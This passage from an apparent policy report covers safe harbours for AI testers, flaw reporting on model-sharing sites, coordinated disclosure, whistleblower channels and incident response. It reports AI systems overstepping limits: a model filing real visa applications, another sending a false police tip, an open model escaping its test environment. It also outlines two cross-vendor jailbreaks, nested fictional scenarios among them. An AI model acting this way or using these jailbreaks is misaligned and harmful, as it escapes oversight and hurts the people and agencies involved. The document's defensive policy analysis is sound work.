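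The Register's legal argument seems stronger for ordinary prompts, but the lack of threats is weak evidence that nobody is afraid. Supporters had also proposed wording that covered online services only with the owner's or operator's permission, and the Register pointed out that people with permission don't need an exemption. NTIA wanted to drop the permission requirement, which would have made the exemption more useful.

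The decision gives testers a good argument if a company threatens them under section 1201, but a court could still disagree. The decision also deals only with services that companies run online. Breaking encryption to study bias in a product could still be illegal, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on ten proposed classes of exemptions, but does not say whether AI research is among them. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one concerning medical devices. The protection for security research should therefore continue until 2030, but testers who study bias would have to wait until October 2027 for any new exemption.

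### Illegal material produced during a test

The image that appears to show a child is the most serious legal problem in the example. US federal law prohibits possessing child sexual abuse material and makes no general exception for AI safety research. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. The law on wholly synthetic images is less settled, because courts have protected the private possession of some obscene material. A tester should not rely on this protection, since it can be hard to tell whether an image depicts a real child.

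In Britain, generating a child sexual abuse image with an AI model can count as "making" it, and the defence of having a legitimate reason to possess such an image does not cover making one. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate these images. That would help specialists, but not a researcher who comes across such an image while studying something else.

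Possessing text can also be illegal. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 covers information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which might include a chatbot's bomb-making instructions. Academic research and journalism count as reasonable excuses, but a hobbyist testing a jailbreak has a less certain defence. There seem to be no publicly known prosecutions of good-faith AI testers under any of these laws.

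### Anti-hacking and copyright law in Britain and the EU

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer intending to gain access that one knows is unauthorised. It has no specific defence for research, including security research. Someone who enters a jailbreak through their own account has permission to use the service, but it is unclear whether the terms of service can limit that permission enough to make the prompt a crime.

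A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional, unauthorised access to a computer system when someone gets past a security measure, except in minor cases. Its preamble says that breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal liability. This favours testers, but national laws differ. Belgium, for example, has protected people who report security vulnerabilities under set rules since 2023, but this protection probably would not cover someone reporting a finding of bias.

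European copyright law gives anyone entitled to use a copy of a program some freedom to observe, study and test it, and a contract cannot remove that freedom. Britain has kept a similar rule. These rules may help someone who downloads a model, though it is uncertain whether a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) count as a computer program. Users of an online service usually have no copy to study. As in the United States, there seems to be no reported case against a good-faith AI tester under these anti-hacking or copyright laws.

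### What the proposed protections would cover

In 2024 a group of researchers asked AI developers to make two voluntary promises, set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits if testers followed established disclosure practices, and a technical safe harbour would protect testers' accounts from termination. Both would cover research on any flaw, including outputs that a company's terms prohibit. The group also suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers for access and that independent reviewers could hear appeals against suspensions. The group had examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

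Many companies already offer some kind of safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour wording in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. But these promises may cover only security, as the one in IBM's policy does (IBM, 2025).

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard clause, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, for companies that want to cover other AI research too. A company that adopts it treats good-faith AI research as authorised, which weakens any claim of unauthorised access under the CFAA. The company also commits not to sue or report the tester, even for bypassing technical protections, and to waive conflicting terms "on a limited basis". If someone else sues, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith. The clause covers only research that the tester reports to the company, on systems that the company owns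 or controls. It is optional, whereas HackerOne turns on its older clause for security research by default in new programmes.

Here is how the remedies would probably apply to the image test, assuming that the researcher reports the findings to the developer:

| Act | Legal safe harbour | Protection from suspension | Independent review | HackerOne's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending 2,000 prompts by script | No lawsuit | Account stays open | Reviewer can approve access beforehand | No lawsuit; conflicting terms waived |
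| Getting past the content filter | No lawsuit | Account stays open | Reviewer can approve access beforehand | No lawsuit; conflicting terms waived |
| Opening a second account after a ban | Probably no lawsuit | Makes a second account unnecessary | Researcher can appeal instead | Unclear, as it does not promise to restore accounts |
| Keeping the image that may show a child | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
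| Repeating the test on a rival service | Only if the rival makes the same promise | Only if the rival makes the same promise | Only if the rival accepts the reviewer's decision | Only if the rival adopts the clause |
| Publishing the results | Protected if the researcher follows disclosure practices | Account stays open | Depends on the terms of access | Research protected; the clause sets no date for publication |

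A company can waive its own right to sue outside testers, but it cannot authorise a crime or waive a competitor's right to sue. Only legislation could protect testers in those cases.

### Telling researchers from attackers

Developers worry that malicious users will claim to be researchers. Someone who wants bomb-making instructions could enter the same prompts as an honest tester and, if caught, say they were testing the system's safety.

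Supporters of safe harbours reply that protection should depend on testers' conduct rather than what they call themselves. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* calls for standard rules of engagement, which tell testers in advance how to behave. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for example, tells security researchers to do only what is needed to prove a vulnerability exists, to avoid taking or deleting data, and to coordinate the timing of publication. HackerOne's clause treats demanding payment before revealing a flaw, or copying a system to build a competitor, as possible signs of bad faith.

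A reviewer can then compare the tester's conduct with the rules. According to *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, people who did illegal research or failed to take reasonable steps towards responsible disclosure would lose protection in a later investigation. The developer should not be the only judge, because the findings may embarrass it. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that the two sides should try to agree on whether research was in good faith and consult common best practices if they can't. It also says that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. But it names no arbitrator, so an unresolved dispute could still end up in court.

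Review after the fact works better for lawsuits than for suspensions. A court has time to examine logs and correspondence, whereas a developer may have to decide within minutes whether to block an account. If the prompts concern bias, leaving the account open during a review does little harm. If the prompts are extracting instructions for a biological weapon, the user may have everything they need before the review begins, so vetting testers in advance is reasonable.

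Developers should not do all of that vetting themselves, because they could use it to exclude critics. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them get work. Some members may take part for only five to ten hours a year, according to the same report. An independent body could apply the same safety checks without a product to protect.

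## Reporting at model hosts, and flaws shared by many systems

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight image editor, which anyone can download and run. It will undress the person in a photograph if a user asks. Someone fine-tunes the model, training it further to make its pictures more realistic, and uploads the new version to a model-sharing site. A small company rents computers from a cloud host and runs that version in a photo app. A woman who later finds a fake nude of herself may know the app's name, but probably not which model it uses.

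The app's maker can switch the feature off if she complains, but the model will keep working everywhere else. The original developer, if she manages to find it, can train a safer version but can't make anyone install it.

| Link in the chain | What it can detect | What it can fix or withdraw | Whom it can warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Flaws in its own tests, but little of what happens on other people's computers | Future versions and its own download page | Readers of that page, known customers |
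| Model-sharing site | Uploads, downloads and complaints, plus actual use if it also runs the model | Pages, files and accounts on its site | The uploader and visitors |
| Fine-tuner | Flaws in its own version | Its own version | Users of that version |
| Cloud host | The customer's account and computer use, often not the images | The customer's access to its computers | The customer |
| Deployer | Requests, images and complaints in its app | The feature, its filters, the choice of model | Its own users |

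Repairs don't spread down this chain automatically. If the developer fixes the original model, the fine-tuner has to repeat the extra training on the fixed weights, and the app's maker has to switch to the retrained model. Each of them has to hear about the flaw first. FLARE-AI, the reporting form described earlier, doesn't solve this yet, as Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

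The division of responsibility is unclear even on a single site. Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing models, also hosts "Spaces", web apps that let visitors use a model without downloading it. In July 2026 Senator Margaret Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company about fake sexual images. She asked what part Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any other service provider each play in preventing misuse. She also asked how someone could notify the company that its tools had produced an intimate image of them.

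### How Hugging Face handles reports

A user can report a model through a menu on its page by choosing a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion. Public discussion works well if a model is broken or biased, because other users can confirm the problem. It is a poor channel for the woman in the photograph, who would have to describe the image in public, and for anyone reporting a jailbreak that others could copy. Hugging Face told Transformer that it also accepts reports by email (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*).

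Hugging Face has preferred to let the model's owner respond first. In 2023 its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* asked owners to make reasonable efforts to address reports. For high-risk models, the company would consider making them less visible, asking the owner to restrict access, or disabling access itself. Its current rules, archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also let it suspend or close accounts. Going to the owner first makes sense when the owner made an honest mistake, but it mostly gives an owner who built the model for abuse time to move it elsewhere.

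Owners can also "gate" a model so that users have to request access. Approval can be automatic, in which case gating keeps almost nobody out. But according to Hugging Face, users who request access to a gated dataset, for example, share their username and email address with its owners. An owner who later discovers a flaw therefore has a list of people to warn. The owner can also revoke a user's access at any time, though this doesn't delete files the user has already downloaded.

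There is good evidence that Hugging Face enforced its rules weakly on image-editing Spaces. It prohibits sexual content made without consent, but AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine models behind the top-ranked Spaces undressed a person in a test picture when given one plain request. In a wider review of nearly 500 Spaces, the group found evidence of output moderation in only 3% and found none that checked prompts or uploaded images.

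AI Forensics, a watchdog group, also set up its own Spaces to see what people would ask for. It didn't advertise them for sexual content, but 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Anyone running such a Space could therefore detect the problem quickly by looking at the requests.

Hugging Face reportedly answered that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week after publishing its findings, AI Forensics described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. They could both be right, because testing each Space takes far less work than checking every request. Hugging Face's objection is therefore not a reason to skip the test, though the site would have to repeat it because an owner could swap in another model after passing. Brandstätter (2026)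 reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission said it was examining the findings.

### What removal cannot do

Removing a model from a site stops new downloads there but doesn't affect copies that people have already made, which run without any connection to the site or the developer. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public gives other users a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and modify its contents through the site's services. If the uploader closes their account, Hugging Face tries to delete the uploader's own repositories but not the copies that others have made.

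Models removed from one host can quickly reappear on another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, another model-sharing site, banned models that recreate the likeness of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face by July, under names such as "LORA" or "Test model" that hid what the models did. Visitors could use a separate website to identify each model.

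That is roughly a tenth of the deleted models, although the users were still uploading more. The ban may therefore have made many models harder to find, at least for a while, but it also moved some of them to a site where their pages didn't show what they were for. When Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models in its article, the company removed only some of them.

Hosts could catch some of these copies by sharing file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have the same hash. Civitai had published hashes for its models, and the archivists' website used them to help people find copies. Hugging Face could have used those hashes to block the uploads. However, even a slight change to a file produces a different hash, so matching hashes would miss fine-tuned copies.

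### Flaws that work on several developers' models

Some flaws, called transferable flaws, work with little or no change against several developers' models, even when those models share no weights. If someone reports such a flaw to only one developer, the others remain exposed unless that developer passes the report on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Researchers had repeatedly asked the team where to report flaws that affected several developers.

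The best-documented example of a coordinated response comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University team that has long coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two methods, which different people reported. In the first, "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safeguards don't apply. In the second, the user asks the model how it should not reply to a request, then alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service. Inception worked on eight, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

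CERT/CC notified five companies on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its notice on April 25, which gave most of them 50 days to respond but X only 17. The notice includes a statement from only one of the seven companies, DeepSeek, which called the first method a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six as "unknown", but also wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, so readers can't tell which services were still vulnerable. CERT/CC spared the two reporters from having to warn all seven companies alone, but it could not make the companies respond.

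### A coordination centre for AI flaws

Several researchers want a permanent body to do this for AI flaws of all kinds. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) complained that AI harm reporting was ad hoc and had no structured process for disclosing flaws. Ghosh and Kaffee worked at Hugging Face. Participants at a workshop later that year called for better infrastructure for sharing flaw reports. The resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a centre to coordinate disclosure. A tester would report a flaw once, and the centre would find out who else was affected and tell them.

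Parts of such a centre already exist. Someone using FLARE-AI can choose CERT/CC as a recipient. CERT/CC's staff then review the report and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The staff can also check whether other vendors share the problem. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that runs CERT/CC, explains there that a person who spots a problem in one system usually isn't doing this.

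If a jailbreak affects several commercial chatbots, a centre should tell the developers first, because each can update its service for every user at once. The developers should agree on a single publication date, since a company that announced its fix early would expose the others to attack.

For open-weight models, the centre should also tell the major hosts and deployers before publication, so that they have time to add filters or change models, because waiting for the developer's fix does little for people who run older copies. Telling more organisations makes a leak more likely. For a flaw that attackers could use to cause serious harm, it seems best to tell only a small group and delay publication briefly. A flaw like the dangerous painkiller answer needs hardly any delay.

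A central collection of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI traced to its own agents. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports by default, but an organisation that coordinates repairs over several weeks has to keep them somewhere.

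CERT/CC can also give a flaw an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list that security staff worldwide use to confirm they are discussing the same problem. Authorised organisations assign the identifiers, and MITRE handles disputes. The system works best when a flaw affects a particular version of a product. But developers often change a hosted model without showing users the version, and there is no clear boundary between vulnerable and safe versions when a flaw is intermittent. An identifier would still help with Inception, because staff at eight companies could use it to refer to the same method, but users could not tell from it whether their chatbot was safe.

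### The Frontier Model Forum

Large developers also share safety information privately, under a voluntary agreement that members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, signed in March 2025. The first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, and the Forum designed the arrangement to comply with competition law.

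Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, goes in several directions and depends on trust, and companies usually do it before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria. It normally goes one way, and the law usually requires it. Of the two, the Forum does only information sharing. Its slides for a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), state that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

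As with near-misses, the Forum expects companies to share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report. That concern is reasonable for early warnings and half-understood findings, but it would be a poor reason to exempt a serious incident from reporting just because a company had already mentioned it to its competitors. The distinction between members sharing information and companies notifying an authority also leaves out reports that outside testers send to several companies.

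The Forum says sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its members, but it doesn't identify those improvements, so outsiders can't judge how much sharing achieves. Its narrow membership is a clearer weakness. Of the eight services that Inception affected, five belonged to participating companies. A warning that stayed within the Forum would not have reached DeepSeek, Mistral or X. The Forum says it wants to include more developers and explore sharing with governments.

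| System | Who can contribute | Who receives the information | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Recipients the reporter chooses | Nothing, unless the reporter or a recipient publishes |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Companies that its staff think are affected | A notice, if CERT/CC publishes one |
| CVE system | Anyone can ask, but only authorised organisations assign identifiers | Everyone who uses the list | An identifier and a description |
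| Frontier Model Forum | Participating companies | Other participating companies | Whatever general lessons the Forum releases |

### Open models and widely installed agents

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting rules focused on the largest developers have a similar gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, their paper for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act, which covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, what tools they have and where people use them.

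Matias and Zhang's strongest example is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A developer that had released such a model would have no logs of the attack and might never hear of it. Matias and Zhang also point to Meta's Muse, an agent system that quickly reached more than four million users. Muse shows how fast agents can spread, but it is weaker evidence of a gap because Meta is the kind of large developer these rules are meant to cover.

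Open models can also misbehave without an attacker. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. If the same thing happened on a customer's computers, the customer might be the only one able to notice.

Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, but it is hard to decide who must report. If an agent built on a fine-tuned open model empties a company's bank account, those involved include the developer that trained the model, someone else who weakened its safeguards, the host that distributed it, another person who connected it to payment tools, and the company that installed it. Each could plausibly blame another. Requiring all of them to report would produce duplicate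 reports from people who know little about the event, and some of them may be hobbyists who can't be found. If the law instead applies based on training cost, a developer can at least tell in advance whether it is covered.

Basing each duty on what a party can see and do would be more practical. The company running the agent has the logs, so it should report the incident and name the model and tools involved. The host can warn other users and remove the flawed version, and the developer can test whether the original model has the same flaw. This still fails for a worm, because the person running it is a criminal who won't report it. The first reports would have to come from victims and the security staff who help them. Matias and Zhang's proposal for infrastructure that makes reporting easier matters most in such cases, since victims gain little from filling in a long form about a model they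 never chose to use.

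## How employees and contractors can raise safety concerns

An engineer at an AI developer might learn that managers have cut a three-week test for biological risks to four days so that a new model can launch on time. Users would see only the finished product, and an auditor might receive a report on the four-day test that doesn't mention the original plan. The engineer would know that the test had been shortened, and might also know who objected and what answer they got.

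Staff also work with new models before the public does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on safety, partly through a survey. In its answers, OpenAI said it had deployed its most capable public model widely inside the company before outside safety tests of the model ended. Until those tests ended, OpenAI's staff were the people most likely to notice the model misbehaving at work.

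### Lawful but dangerous decisions

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An AI company that drops a safety test may not break any law, so an engineer fired for complaining about it might have no legal claim. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in comments on a draft Californian policy report, argued for protecting reports of risk as well as reports of violations. Some US laws already do this for federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and for railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

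Protection can also depend on who receives the report. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, points to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*. Under that ruling, the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI also cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that people who report internally can still face retaliation, but it doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier, because most people probably go to their employer first. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

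### What an internal channel needs

In a case like the engineer's, contractors need access to the reporting channel, since they may have run the test. Anonymous reporters need a way to answer questions, or the investigation will stop at the first unclear point. Even an anonymous report may reveal who wrote it if only five people knew the original schedule. The manager who cut the test can't investigate the report, and company lawyers are a doubtful choice because their duty is to the company. If the chief executive approved the cut, the report has to reach the board. A 30-day deadline for replying is too long if the model launches in a week.

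OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Managers who intentionally break the company's testing rules, for example, commit misconduct. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, checks the investigating team for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

A report about a cut that the rules allowed is treated as an AI safety concern and has no deadline. OpenAI's Compliance team consults experts and may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. Otherwise, it can pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation" and doesn't promise to delay a launch during the review.

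The softer process is defensible because researchers often disagree in good faith about how much testing is enough, and a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule them. But this doesn't explain the missing deadline, since safety reports are the most likely to become useless if they are answered late.

### Three companies compared

The OpenAI column below comes mainly from the company's policy. The other two columns rely mostly on what the companies told the Future of Life Institute in its 2026 survey and an earlier one (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

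| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | The full policy | The policy on breaches of its safety framework, but not its general whistleblowing policy | Google's code of conduct |
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and others working for it | Current and former employees, contractors, suppliers | The same groups, with fewer channels for former employees and contractors |
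| Anonymity | Hotline that allows two-way messages | Anonymous reporting with technical safeguards | Anonymous reporting with technical safeguards |
| Investigation | Compliance and experts review safety concerns; other teams may lead on misconduct | Investigators need no management approval | Investigators need no management approval |
| Escalation | Compliance can take a safety concern to a board committee | Staff can report to the board | Staff can escalate internally or to regulators if the company misses a deadline |
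| Deadlines | 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | None that the institute gave credit for | 7 days to acknowledge, 30 for an update, 90 for an outcome |
| Retaliation | Prohibited; may lead to dismissal | Prohibited, with set penalties | Prohibited, with set penalties |
| Route outside | Any authority, without telling OpenAI first | Regulators and, in some cases, others outside the company | Regulators and, in some cases, others outside the company |

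Google DeepMind has the best deadlines in the table, but outsiders can't check them because the company hasn't published the policy. It reported no changes in 2026. The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of each company's arrangements out of 10, and the averages were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. These averages are too rough to rank the three. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, even though OpenAI's policy clearly offers it, and gave Google 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, despite Google's survey answer.

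The gap between these three and most of the others is more convincing. Meta scored 4.7, but xAI scored 1.0 and the remaining four companies scored 0.5 or less. Part of that gap is due to secrecy, because the institute gave 0 wherever it found no information.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) judged OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any leading developer had published by January 2026. The revised policy at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but it still offers no appeal. It is also unclear whether employees could enforce its promise of no retaliation in court where no law already protects them.

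### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives some staff at frontier developers (those training the largest models) legal rights that don't depend on company policy. It also requires companies to report certain incidents to the state.

The protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A member of the biological testing team would qualify, but a salesperson who saw the same messages probably would not. Contractors don't qualify either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

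A covered employee can report two kinds of concern and needs only reasonable cause to believe them:

- **A violation of the Act.** A large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own safety framework. If the framework promised a three-week test, the engineer can report the broken promise.
- **A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.** This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also help create a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

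The second category can protect the engineer even if cutting the test was lawful, but the threshold is high. A chatbot that recommends dangerous doses of a painkiller wouldn't meet it, no matter how many people it harmed, because the harm isn't one of the three types.

The employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever made the report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

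An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps employees considerably, since an employer can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

Luskin (2025) criticises SB 53's whistleblower provisions overall but credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff their rights. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors. The company may provide them anyway, but an employee who reads only the policy wouldn't know to expect them. Staff outside the covered group can still report violations of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law, but they don't get the new protection for reporting dangers that don't break the law.

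### European and federal law

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects many more people. OpenAI's appendix for EU staff lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among those protected. It also says that going to the press may be protected in limited circumstances, for example if an authority fails to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of EU law, which now include breaches of the AI Act. According to Longterm Wiki, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, launched an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, about nine months before the start of explicit whistleblower protection under the Act in August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, so cutting an evaluation short might be a breach.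 An engineer in San Francisco could report it to the AI Office but probably couldn't rely on European law to protect their job.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI whistleblowers across the United States. It covers reports of AI security vulnerabilities as well as violations, so an employee wouldn't always have to identify an illegal act. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and that those who faced retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties, and it was still in committee as of June 2026. Grassley's office announced that 22 groups had written in support, and argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from talking to the government.

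### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

The senator's concern has a clear precedent. The Information reports that OpenAI drew criticism in May 2024 for making departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company) to keep equity they had already earned. A public warning could have been extremely expensive for someone with most of their wealth in OpenAI shares.

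OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, gave the company credit but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. Hilton had signed an open letter that June asking for stronger protection. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their claim that staff could have faced penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower rewards.

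OpenAI has since dropped the equity condition. It published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and now says it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides agree not to criticise each other. When it published the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) explained that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Google DeepMind also has clauses that limit public disclosure but not reports to regulators. Anthropic gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and has told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain no restrictions that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

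Non-disparagement agreements can still have serious consequences elsewhere. The institute describes how Meta used one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping model weights and training methods secret. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections because the protections might expose trade secrets. But a law can protect reports to regulators without letting employees publish secrets. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, does this.

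### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly, Huamani (2026) reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also urged other staff to rethink their work. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he had left before any of his equity vested. By contrast, OpenAI's old terms could have cost people equity they had already earned if they refused to promise silence.

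There seems to be no public account of whether Coxon first used a formal internal channel or what answer he received, so his departure can't show that Anthropic's channel failed. His complaint would have been hard to resolve through any such channel because he objected to the direction of the whole industry, while Anthropic's published policy deals with breaches of its own safety framework. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect his posts on X, because he addressed them to the public.

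A former Google DeepMind employee gives a clearer account of raising a concern internally. Google removed its bans on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, then said that its principles had not changed. Transformer reports that the employee pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues shared the disappointment, and later quit after trying to stop a deal with the Pentagon. The company let staff object but did not change course. The employee had raised the concern in a discussion among colleagues, not in a formal report that someone had a duty to investigate.

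Figures on how staff use the formal channels would be better evidence than resignations. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, how often retaliation follows and whether the people who made the reports were satisfied. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies it assessed a 0 for measuring these things. Anthropic has informally given METR, an independent evaluator, some information about how its channel is used, but has not committed to publishing this information regularly.

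## What a developer does between detecting an incident and telling others

A developer may learn from an employee, an outsider or an automated monitor that one of its agents has exceeded its limits. It then has to stop the agent, save the evidence, work out what happened and warn the people affected. Some of these tasks conflict. For example, shutting down a test quickly can erase the record of what the agent did.

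The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 divides the work into ten practices at five stages. The last column below applies them to the earlier case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications to the real State Department website when its practice form failed to load.

| Stage | Practices | What they could mean for the visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Let the model reach only the practice form; decide who is on call |
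| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Raise an alarm if the model contacts any other website; check that the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the session's records; stop every test with the same setup |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Show that a broken practice form no longer leads to the real one |
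| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Send the State Department a list of the applications; tell the agencies that track incidents; publish an account |

The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit security gaps frequently. An agent should have only the access its task requires and run on computers that the developer discards afterwards. Any network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway that, where possible, allows only listed destinations. Staff should practise their response and agree in advance how to score an incident's severity. The agencies leave severity scores to future work, so two companies could still score the same event differently.

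Other details are also unsettled. In November NIST published IR 8621, its report on the May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. The report lists future work on monitoring, evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities, along with an update to NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The mandate comes from the federal AI Action Plan, which calls for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine, as Raunak and Cihon told the workshop.

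### Five cases and three delays

The false tip to the Philadelphia police has the best-documented dates of the 2026 cases. Anthropic's model sent the tip in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. News coverage had begun by October 9, and the police criticised a delay of roughly two months, according to Hoefer.

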